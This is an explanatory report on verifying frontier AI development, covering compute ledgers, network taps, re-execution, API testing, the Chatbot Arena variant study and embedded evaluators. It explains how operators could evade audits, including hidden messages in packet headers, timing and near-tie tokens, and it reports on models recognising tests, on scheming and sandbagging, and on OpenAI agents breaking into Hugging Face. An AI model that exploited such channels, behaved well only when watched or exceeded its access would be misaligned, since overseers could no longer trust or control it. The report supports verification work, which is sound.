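| Serving customers | The customer's account, the model, the number of tokens, and whether the output feeds into training |
| Internal use of models | The account, the model, the number of tokens, whether the output feeds into training, and any AI research jobs it launched |
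| Monitoring | Who owns the job, the model, the number of tokens, and which work it monitors |

The company also keeps transcripts of what its models read and wrote, except where it has promised not to retain the data. The links between jobs matter because AI agents now start many experiments themselves. An auditor who finds a large unexplained experiment can trace it back to the agent that launched it, and perhaps from there to a person.

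The company then converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an H100, and uses AI classifiers and human reviewers to sort the jobs. Larsen and Dean define capabilities work as anything that helps make AI more capable, even if it also improves safety. This includes training models, experimenting with algorithms, preparing data, and using models internally for any of these purposes. The broad definition seems sensible, because a company could otherwise describe much of its research as safety work.

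Chips that are switched off, broken or kept as spares are counted separately as idle. In the illustrative disclosure, they account for 7% of the company's compute, nearly twice as much as research unrelated to capabilities. An obvious way to hide work would be to report busy chips as idle, but a power meter could help check for this, since busy chips draw far more power.

Larsen and Dean suggest that the company publish the results regularly, for example every two weeks. Each disclosure would include the method, an error estimate, any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve, and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classed as unrelated to capabilities. The choice would be random but weighted by compute, so a large mislabelled project would be more likely to appear than a small one.

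One proposal is for companies to publish these figures where lying has consequences. They would first appear in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish, and later in financial disclosures or under a dedicated law. An executive who might be liable for a false figure would have a reason to check it internally, but this does not help if the executive is the one lying.

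*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) divides an independent auditor's work into checking that the compute the auditor can see is allocated as the company claims and checking that there is no other compute. A chained log would help with the first task, because the company could not relabel past jobs after learning which ones the auditor wanted to examine. Re-execution could confirm that a sampled job matches its log entry. Even with both, someone would still have to judge whether an experiment counted as capabilities research.

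To check for computing left out of the ledger, the auditor needs a count of the company's chips. A company with 10,000 chips has 3.36 million GPU-hours in two weeks, and the ledger entries, including idle time, should add up to that. This check can't detect chips missing from the count or work the company does on someone else's chips. Larsen and Dean are particularly worried about this use of outside compute and about mislabelled research, because a company could drift into either without an outright lie. They recommend that each disclosure state that the company is doing neither.

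Larsen and Dean argue that this baseline is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would make cheating more valuable and companies would put more effort into finding loopholes. They think additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under strong pressure to cheat. This estimate is for a system that nobody has built yet. They also say they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal, which they published quickly because they consider the situation urgent.

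With a 6% error, the ledger could show that a company had slowed down substantially, but it would be much less useful for ruling out a single secret training run. Larsen and Dean consider a cap of 15% on the share of compute that goes to capabilities research. If the error is 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reported 15% could really be using 21%, which would still be a large reduction from the 64% in their example. But for a company with a million H100s, 6% is 60,000 chips, which could cross the EU's threshold in about five days.

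## Network taps that record a cluster's traffic

Network taps could help an auditor find jobs that a company left out of its compute ledger. The chips that train a frontier model exchange intermediate results over cables, and the finished model and its answers also have to leave the data centre over a cable. A tap can record this traffic, so the auditor doesn't have to rely on the operator to report it.

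Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, recommends starting at the boundary of the data centre, where there is much less traffic than between the machines inside. A unit of 256 Nvidia GPUs serving customers produces about 385,000 tokens a second. At 250 bytes per token, including the formatting around it, that is roughly 0.1 gigabytes a second. By comparison, the cables between server racks carry about 400 gigabytes a second, according to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*

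### The Secure Gateway Device

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detailed design for a boundary tap called the Secure Gateway Device. The device would usually sit just behind the equipment that decrypts incoming traffic, so it would handle readable data. It would copy the contents of every packet of data in both directions, compute a hash of each group of packets, and send only the hashes to the verifier. The operator would store the contents in case the verifier later asks to check them.

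The verifier doesn't get the traffic's contents because they include customers' prompts and the operator's trade secrets. The hashes work much like the fingerprints of a chained training log, except that here the verifier's device makes the record.

A verifier could recover very short messages from their hashes. Chatbots often send answers one token at a time, and a model has only about 200,000 possible tokens, so the verifier could hash them all and look for matches. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could work out predictable sequences of up to about seven tokens within a month. They suggest sending at least ten tokens together or hashing many packets at once.

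Each packet also has a header with delivery details, some of which the sender can choose freely. An operator could hide messages in those choices or in the timing of the packets. The device therefore overwrites the free fields with random values and releases packets on a fixed schedule.

The operator and the verifier each commit to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two to produce the random values. This prevents either side from controlling the values, which it could otherwise use to send messages of its own. If the operator commits to 0110 and the verifier to 1011, the device compares them digit by digit and writes 1 wherever they differ, which gives 1101.

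The verifier supplies the processor that computes the hashes, so the operator worries that it will send out more than hashes. An optical splitter, a piece of fused glass fibre that divides a beam of light in two, gives the operator a copy of everything the processor sends. The operator recomputes the hashes from its own data and checks that they match. It also re-times the outgoing signal to remove any message hidden in its timing. A second splitter sends a copy of the re-timed signal to the verifier's processor, which can check that the operator didn't change the hashes.

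The alternative to this arrangement is a chip that both sides trust, but nobody knows how to make one for rival states. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides can trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. A glass splitter has no logic to sabotage, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope.

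Cankaya and colleagues leave several problems to others: deciding which workloads should be legal, specifying how to re-run them, guarding the building, looking for undeclared chips and limiting hidden messages sent into the data centre. The device is meant to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving the cluster, but it cannot directly stop the work itself.

Nobody has tested the complete device in hardware. The researchers' software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while their worst-case estimate for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs is about 320,000 megabits a second. The gap is less worrying because other teams have built equipment that cleans packet headers at 100,000 megabits a second, and several devices could share the load.

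### From a customer's request to a verdict

The gateway only collects evidence. Cankaya's system overview, a working draft written for the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how a verifier could use that evidence. The draft assumes that the operator and the verifier are rival states with the best hackers in the world.

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot to summarise a contract:

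1. **Capture.** The request and the answer cross the tapped cable, mixed with other traffic. The tap does not know where one message ends and the next begins.
2. **Commitment.** The tap hashes the packets and sends the hashes to both sides. Each side notes when they arrive, because a timestamp from the tap could itself contain a hidden message.
3. **Storage.** The operator keeps the contents, or a way to reproduce them exactly, and writes a manifest saying which hashes belong to which request.
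4. **Challenge.** Months later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, including those for the contract summary. The operator loads the matching contents into an isolated room inside its own data centre.
5. **Re-execution.** At least three separate computer systems, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party, check the contents against the hashes. They then run the request again and check whether it complied with the rules.
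6. **Verdict.** If the systems agree, a minimal result leaves the room. It amounts to a yes or a no, and a no can point to the hashes of the suspicious data.

Re-running the request takes powerful AI chips, which are hard to secure. A simpler computer therefore sends the chips the request but withholds the operator's answer, so a compromised chip can't copy it to fake a match. The simpler computer then compares the chips' answer with the operator's.

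If the operator can't produce contents that match a hash, it fails the check. A re-run that gives a different answer is harder to interpret, because the cause could be cheating, a software bug or a faulty chip. The draft calls for an agreed procedure to investigate such cases but doesn't specify one. Without one, an operator could blame every mismatch on a malfunction, or a verifier could treat all malfunctions as violations.

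Random sampling keeps the amount of re-execution small. If 3,000 randomly chosen records all pass, the verifier can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.1% of all records are false, regardless of the total number of records. In the draft's example, a fleet of 200,000 GPUs handles 17 billion requests a day, so 0.1% would be 17 million. An operator that falsified that many every day would have a 5% chance of passing one audit and about a 1 in 8,000 chance of passing three. The audits would almost certainly miss a single forbidden request.

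Even if every record is true, the chips may also have done unrecorded work. Cankaya and colleagues argue that enough verified work would leave no time for anything else, but this holds only if the chips were busy. Customer demand rises and falls, so a verifier would also have to account for spare capacity, perhaps by using power meters.

### Re-running an answer despite numerical noise

As with repeated training, rounding can produce slightly different numbers when the same request is run again. A small difference can change a word, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. DiFR (divergence from reference), which Karvonen and colleagues published in 2025, lets a verifier compare answers despite this noise.

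A language model gives every possible next token a score. To vary its answers, the software can add a random number to each score and choose the token with the highest total. All the random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that the verifier can reuse, so the re-run should nearly always choose the same token. If the re-run's totals are 8.41 for "contract" and 8.40 for "agreement", rounding could plausibly explain why the operator's model chose "agreement", but not why it chose a token with a total of 3.

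The verifier already has the whole answer, so it can score all the tokens at once, which is faster than generating them one by one. DiFR can reveal that an operator used another model, or stored the model's parameters at lower precision, if the change has a larger effect than the noise. Guessing the most likely token each time is not enough to pass. *Fides*, an open-source software test bed for these ideas, includes a test showing that the method also responds to the scores of the other tokens.

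An operator could still use near ties to hide messages in ordinary answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate, based on experiments by Rinberg and colleagues, that this channel could carry about 0.1 bits per token. If 200,000 GPUs each produced 2,000 tokens a second, that would come to 40 million bits a second, enough to send the 200-gigabyte model from the EU example out of the data centre in about 11 hours. This is a worst case, in which the cluster runs at full capacity and the operator controls every answer, but it is by far the largest leak the researchers found. Faked hardware failures could carry only about a thousand bits a day.

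Repeating the computation exactly would close most of this gap. The system overview recommends that operators record the chip model, the software versions, how they divided the model among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. A verifier could then add the numbers in the original order and get identical results. Cankaya has demonstrated this on a model with 4 billion parameters, using software not yet optimised for speed.

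Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot that combines network taps and DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200s. This is Amodo's own account, and it includes no detection rates, false alarm rates or completion date.

Amodo has early measurements for a related tool, memory wipes. A verifier fills a machine's memory with random data, then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it. If the operator kept something else in that space, some of the pieces will be missing. This could stop an undeclared training run from saving its progress. Amodo's *Memory Wipes* reports experiments on H200s and estimates that wiping a newer GB200 system would take about 24 hours, or 43 minutes if the verifier skipped the disks. But disks are an obvious place to save progress, so skipping them would leave a large gap.

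### Why the building needs guards

A boundary tap is useful only if the operator has no other way to get data out. A second cable would bypass it. Radio signals, sound and fluctuations on the power lines could also carry data, though usually much less than a cable.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* makes physical security a precondition. Guards or sensors would continuously watch the outside of the building, the cables to the taps, and everyone who enters, including which equipment they touch. The verifier's sensors would monitor for suspicious radio and sound signals but transmit only an alarm. Inspectors would also take random samples of the optical parts for examination. The design uses tamper-evident seals only as an extra layer because a state might be able to defeat them.

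Stopping hidden communication entirely is probably impossible, so the aim is to keep it below about a thousand bits a second. At that rate, a 200-gigabyte model would take about 50 years to leak, but a password or a short instruction would take less than a second. The limit therefore does little against secret work whose result is only a few words long.

The isolated room needs stricter protection, because the verifier's computers handle the operator's secrets there and even a few leaked bits could matter. The room could be as small as three server racks, which would make it much easier to guard than the whole data centre. But placing one in every data centre would create more places where secrets could leak.

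### What taps miss

A verifier can't tap the network of a data centre it doesn't know about. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, a proposed US–Chinese agreement on AI, is meant to solve this by locating every existing AI chip and moving them all to jointly audited data centres, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains.

According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the plan aims to track 98.5% of chips. If it tracked that share of the 20.2 million frontier chips in Epoch AI's count, about 300,000 would go untracked, 30 times as many as in the cluster that could cross the EU's threshold in a month. Their owners would still have to gather enough of them in one building without anyone detecting it.

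Taps can also miss work inside a known data centre. Google groups more than 9,000 AI chips into a single pod, and Cankaya warns that an entire frontier training run could finish without its traffic crossing a tap placed between pods. Inside racks, chips often communicate over copper wires. A splitter can't divide an electrical signal the way it divides light, so a copper tap has to read the signal and resend it. Developing such a tap would require help from chip or equipment makers, and at least a year before manufacturing could begin.

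Cankaya estimates the following hardware costs:

| Where the taps go | What they could record | Share of the data centre's cost | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Prompts, answers and operators' commands | Under 0.01% | Hidden messages in permitted traffic |
| Storage network | Data and models the chips load, and checkpoints they save | 0.3–0.5% | The light may be too weak after splitting |
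| Optical links between chips | Intermediate results of training and inference | 0.2–1.5% | Too much traffic to record in full |

Parts for recording traffic at the boundary would cost little compared with the data centre itself, even if traffic were much heavier than expected. For a data centre with 200,000 GPUs and 100 times the estimated traffic, they would cost $885,000, while xAI's Colossus 1 cost about $9.3 billion.

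Storage would cost more than the taps. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 100,000 GPUs would produce up to 1,260 petabytes of outgoing traffic a year, which would need about €22.5 million of hard drives. They expect compression and more efficient formatting to reduce this by several orders of magnitude. These figures exclude the cost of guards, inspectors and the isolated room.

Re-execution should take little computing power, because the number of checks doesn't grow with the size of the fleet. Zero-knowledge proofs would take more if they replaced the isolated room, but by the system overview's calculation, 100 of a fleet's 200,000 GPUs could still prove about 11,000 requests a day for a 13-billion-parameter model. If all the proofs passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.03% of requests broke the rules. Frontier models are much larger, so each proof would take more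 computing power.

Cankaya was the lead or sole author of the gateway paper, the cost estimates and the system overview, so the agreement among them is weak evidence. The best independent support comes from the German stock exchange, which uses 60 commercial devices to tap and timestamp its trading traffic, partly because regulators require reliable records from traders who may want to hide what they did. However, those devices do not have to withstand a hostile government that owns the building.

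### How soon taps could be ready

Plan A's verification technology would take one to two years to develop, according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, is also optimistic about cost. A podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox puts the initial hardware at less than $10 billion and says that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare. Outsiders can't yet confirm the 99% figure, because Epoch AI has traced only about 78% of frontier chips to their owners.

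Parts of the system could be ready sooner. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration gateway in a few months. According to *Plan A*, the project's list of further work, efforts to adapt existing data centres to run only inference are partly in progress.

The sceptical case rests largely on Amodo's own progress report. According to Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, which describes the report, the methods for re-running and comparing workloads have advanced significantly, but most of the work needed to turn them into a deployed system has not. Amodo graded four essential parts "not on track": securing the servers that re-run the work, reporting the results, making sure the taps are properly installed, and guarding and auditing the site. Attempts to break the re-execution system had not started. Lucid has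 an interest in pointing out the gap because it is building a test bed for such attacks, but it is relaying Amodo's own grades.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* rates re-running outputs as "probably" practical but leaves open whether a verifier could keep hidden messages below 1% of traffic. It considers memory wipes possibly impractical, because a verifier would have to erase more than 99.99% of a server rack's memory to be sure of removing checkpoints.

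The two timelines are easier to reconcile if they refer to different things. One to two years seems plausible for taps that record a cooperative operator's inference traffic. But a system that rival states would trust must first survive determined attacks, and the sceptics give no date for that. Lucid has begun preparing for such attacks on racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team of testers controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures.

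## Testing a model through an API or from inside the laboratory

Meters, logs and network taps could help establish how much computation a company did, and of what kind, but they can't show whether the resulting model will deceive the people supervising it or help someone attack a power grid. Somebody has to test the model to find that out. Most outside testers use an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send a model questions over the internet and receive its answers. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also began letting a few evaluators work inside the companies.

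### What an API tester controls

Suppose a regulator writes 500 questions about breaking into computer networks, sends them through a developer's API and scores the answers. The regulator controls the questions and the scoring, but the developer decides which model answers, runs it on its own machines, and can add instructions or filters that the regulator never sees.

The developer can also read the questions as they arrive. It could train its next model on them, and that training alone might explain a better score the following year. Some developers promise not to keep testers' questions, but testers can't check this unless hardware hides the questions from the developer.

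A test through an API can therefore go wrong even if the questions are good and the scoring is fair. The best-documented example comes from a public leaderboard rather than a safety test.

### Twenty-seven variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns these "battles" into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates the strength of each competitor from who beat whom. On the Arena's scale,

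chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

so a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time. Developers don't control the votes, and visitors don't know whose model they are judging.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined records of 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find unannounced models, they also collected about 5,800 random battles from the site in early 2025, along with the anonymous models' answers about their identity.

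Singh and colleagues found that the Arena let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish the score of only one. Meta had 27 private variants on the main Arena shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had 10. The researchers found none from academic laboratories.

A provider that tests several models and publishes only the highest score gains an advantage even if the models are equally good. Each score is estimated from a limited number of votes, so some are too high and some too low, and the highest is usually too high. Bradley-Terry scores are supposed to come from an unbiased sample of battles, and this selection breaks that assumption.

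Singh and colleagues simulated the effect, but they give two different figures for the gain, about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. Their experiment on the real Arena is more convincing. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of one model without telling the operators. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

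The 17-point gap between the identical copies is well within the margin of error, which was about 21 points for each score. But a provider can gain more from this noise by submitting more entries. If it entered 27 identical copies, the best would score about 21 points above the model's true level on average. Meta's variants were presumably not identical, so Meta could also pick one that visitors actually preferred. Singh and colleagues did not have the variants' scores, so they could not calculate how much Meta gained.

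The bias came from letting the provider choose which score the public saw. Each score was a fair estimate for its model, and nothing in the study suggests that the votes were false. More votes would have reduced the noise, but the public still wouldn't have known about the other 26 attempts.

Private testing also gave companies more of the Arena's questions. When Singh and colleagues ran three variants instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They then trained versions of a model with different amounts of Arena data. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks, which suggests that it had mostly learned what Arena visitors like.

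Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena, so they had an interest in the result. They disclosed that interest, and the scores of the identical copies don't depend on anyone's interpretation.

The Arena's operators disputed the study in a reply on X soon after it appeared. They wrote that their policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could ask for more tests. They also objected to the simulation, arguing that the best of several different models may simply be better. This is a fair point about variants that differ, but it doesn't explain the gap between two identical copies.

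Singh and colleagues wanted the Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit each provider to perhaps three private variants at a time. The operators replied that it made no sense to show scores for models the public could not use. But they agreed to work on a new way of choosing which models appear in battles, which Singh and colleagues had also criticized. The most frequently shown models from Google and OpenAI had appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with 3.3% for those from the startup Reka.

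The operators had already tightened their rules that month because Meta's high-ranking Llama 4 entry turned out to be an experimental version tuned to please human voters, rather than the version Meta released.

### Checking which model answers

Anyone who tests a model through an API may be testing a different model from the one the provider names. The provider could save money by substituting a smaller model or a quantized copy, which stores the parameters at lower precision. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried to detect such substitutions from the outside.

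Large differences between models are fairly easy to detect. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which a classifier identified which of several models wrote a text with about 98% accuracy, and told larger from smaller models in the same series with about 80% accuracy. When they used similar classifiers to tell four models from their quantized copies, accuracy was around 50%, no better than chance.

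Asking the model what it is doesn't help much either. The models usually named their family and developer, but correctly gave their size or precision less than 5% of the time. A provider can also add a hidden instruction that tells one company's model to introduce itself as another's.

In a more sophisticated test, the auditor collects many answers to the same prompts from both the API and a trusted copy of the model, then counts how many tokens match, position by position, in each pair of answers. Suppose two API answers match in 12 places on average, two trusted answers also match in 12, and an API answer matches a trusted one in 9. The test statistic is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If both sources ran the same model, it should be close to zero. To see whether 6 could be due to chance, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and checks how often the statistic is at least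 6.

On smaller models, this test detected quantized copies less than 20% of the time, and usually about 5%, the same rate at which it would wrongly flag an honest provider. It worked better on larger models, but a provider could defeat it by using the quantized copy for only some requests. When one answer in five came from the copy, detection fell to about 5%.

Standard benchmarks also have trouble detecting when a provider has substituted a different model. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and its quantized copy scored 77.8%. On a set of difficult science questions, the quantized copy scored higher than the original. A dishonest provider could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the real model.

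Cai and colleagues got the strongest signal from log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each token it produced. Even a small change to the parameters affects them. But they also vary a little with the hardware and software, and testers can see them only if the provider discloses them. In March 2025, OpenAI's API returned them for the 20 most likely tokens, while Anthropic's returned none.

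They conclude that no software method works reliably against a determined provider. They see more promise in secure enclaves. A cryptographic proof of which model answered would also address the problem.

Most of these tests assume that the auditor has a trusted copy of the model for comparison. This is realistic for models whose parameters anyone can download, but only the developer has the parameters of a closed model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes an audit of relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models. The audit covers 16 models from 10 families, including Claude and GPT. It compares a relay's answers with a fingerprint taken from a reference endpoint and estimates what share of requests the relay sends to a substitute model. If the reference is the developer's own API, such an audit could catch a dishonest reseller, but not a developer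 that gives evaluators one model and its customers another.

### Models that recognise a test

Even if the developer serves the right model, the model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this ability to recognise a test evaluation awareness. In 2025, Needham and colleagues showed several models a mixture of 1,000 test questions and transcripts of real use, and asked which were tests. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. The best models of 2026 are far more capable, so they can probably recognise tests more reliably.

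A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if it changes the model's behaviour. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI that showed this effect. Apollo Research studies scheming, in which an AI covertly works against its developer. A scheming model would have reason to behave well when it suspects a test.

An evaluator is more likely to notice this if it can read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company gave several testers direct access to this reasoning so that they could look for scheming or sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Testers who read the reasoning can still miss these behaviors, since a model may not write down everything that influences its answer.

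Another approach is to read transcripts of the model's ordinary work outside of tests. Those transcripts are on the developer's servers, so an outsider needs more than API access to see them.

### From the API to a desk in the office

In 2025, outside testers had somewhat more than ordinary API access. According to OpenAI, some received early checkpoints or versions with fewer safety measures. They signed non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviewed and approved what they published. Its contracts treated even the outputs of unreleased models as confidential.

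In early 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR ran a broader exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning. The assessment window lasted a month.

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July strengthened the case for testing from inside the laboratory. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a model internally for months before releasing it. The danger a model poses also depends partly on the company's own procedures, such as whether it monitors the model everywhere it runs.

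In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in mid-October that both companies, worried about trade secrets, had sought terms giving them significant control over what the evaluators could publish.

Two days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. They can use nearly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's reports. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and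 the consulting firm Accenture, but its other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI chose four assessors and gave each a narrower task, as *Our first phase of embedded assessments* explained in November. METR will examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. Apollo Research will look for signs that models try to subvert their developers' control. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers, though it also plans to publish some findings.

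Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms of access. Transluce's staff may read a large number of transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and can run some of their own tests. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce may report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like".

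| Arrangement | What the evaluators see | Limits on publication | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's risk assessors | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but has no veto | Ongoing |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays | First phase covers one run |
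| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems | The same, but OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable | Four months |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models | Six weeks |

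Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce's description of its access supports that criticism. OpenAI presents the programme as meeting a different promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside evaluators.

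### What an insider can find

The first results from Anthropic show how much an API test would have missed. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, including the risk that AI would speed up AI research too much. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public report with the private version that METR read. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2, and it called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

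The public statement left out how close the estimate was to the threshold, though it was not false. Nobody could have learned this by querying the model, because it was a fact about the company.

It also affected the verdict. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

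Evaluators can also test a company's safeguards. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. In a similar exercise at OpenAI, which METR reported in October, a METR employee worked with someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Both exercises found vulnerabilities that were new to METR's testers or the companies. A customer with an API key can't examine these systems, because they monitor the company's internal use of its models.

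Access to internal records could also have exposed the selection on Chatbot Arena. An evaluator inside Meta could have asked how many variants the company had entered and what each one scored. This only works if the evaluator sees all the records. Transluce will review tests that OpenAI has selected, and METR will search for misbehaviour within one training run at OpenAI. If the worst behaviour occurred in another run, METR might not see it. The broader access that Anthropic gives reduces this problem, but METR still can't easily tell whether the company's records are complete.

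### Redactions and consent

The public sees much less than the evaluators do. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other AI developers move faster, which is plausible for details of how a company speeds up its research. METR could freely share its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and describe in general terms what they covered.

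This is much better than a redaction that nobody knows about. But readers can't check METR's reasoning without the evidence, so they have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. That judgement was difficult because much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to weigh it.

OpenAI's terms restrict some findings more severely. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about that model. Those results may be the most important, given Apollo Research's argument that some of the worst risks arise before release. Transluce will, however, send its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

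Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule could prevent a mistaken remark from being published as a finding. It also lets OpenAI keep an employee's warning out of the report, although Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

Evaluators also depend on the developer to grant and renew their access. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce will need a new agreement to continue after its six weeks end. The two organisations intend to arrange a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

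Gyges (2026) raised this objection in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, before Anthropic announced its terms. Gyges argued that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR has too few staff and too little independence. METR has acknowledged that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Gyges thinks that rules like those for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw.

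The point about authority seems right. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. Anthropic would damage its reputation if it dismissed METR, but that risk is a weaker protection than a law. The European Commission's power to evaluate models, by contrast, does not depend on the developer's goodwill.

METR's record is some evidence against the charge that it is too close to Anthropic to criticise it. In a review published in May 2026, METR (2026) found that part of an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. In its November review, METR also disagreed with Anthropic about the warning threshold. But both sides considered the risks in these disagreements low. A finding that could delay a major release would strain the relationship much more.

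### What each kind of access costs

Testing through an API is cheap. At $25 per million tokens, 500 answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $12.50. Writing good questions and grading the answers takes far more time and money. The developer has to do almost nothing, since it already runs the service for its customers.

Embedded evaluation takes many more people than testing through an API. Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months at OpenAI, or two person-years for one pilot. Placing six evaluators at each of five large developers all year would take 30 full-time staff, nearly as many as the 36 people in the European Commission's unit for evaluating models. The evaluators would also need experience with frontier models, and AI companies compete to hire people who have it.

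Outside assessors need funding, preferably not from the company they are assessing. Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. OpenAI said in 2025 that it offered to pay all its outside assessors regardless of their results, and that some declined. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, but that has to fund all its research as well as its assessments.

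The main drawbacks for the developer are probably the staff time required and the risk of leaks. Its researchers have to explain their work, and other staff have to check each report for trade secrets. Every evaluator with access is another person hackers could target. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys and later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, and the key gave access only to public models.

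## Secure enclaves: the double-blind test of a Gemini model

An outside tester who uses an API shows the developer every question, and a tester who works inside the company needs its permission to be there. The tester can instead send its questions, and the developer its model, to a secure enclave, an encrypted part of a processor that even the machine's owner should not be able to read. The enclave runs the test without showing either party what the other supplied.

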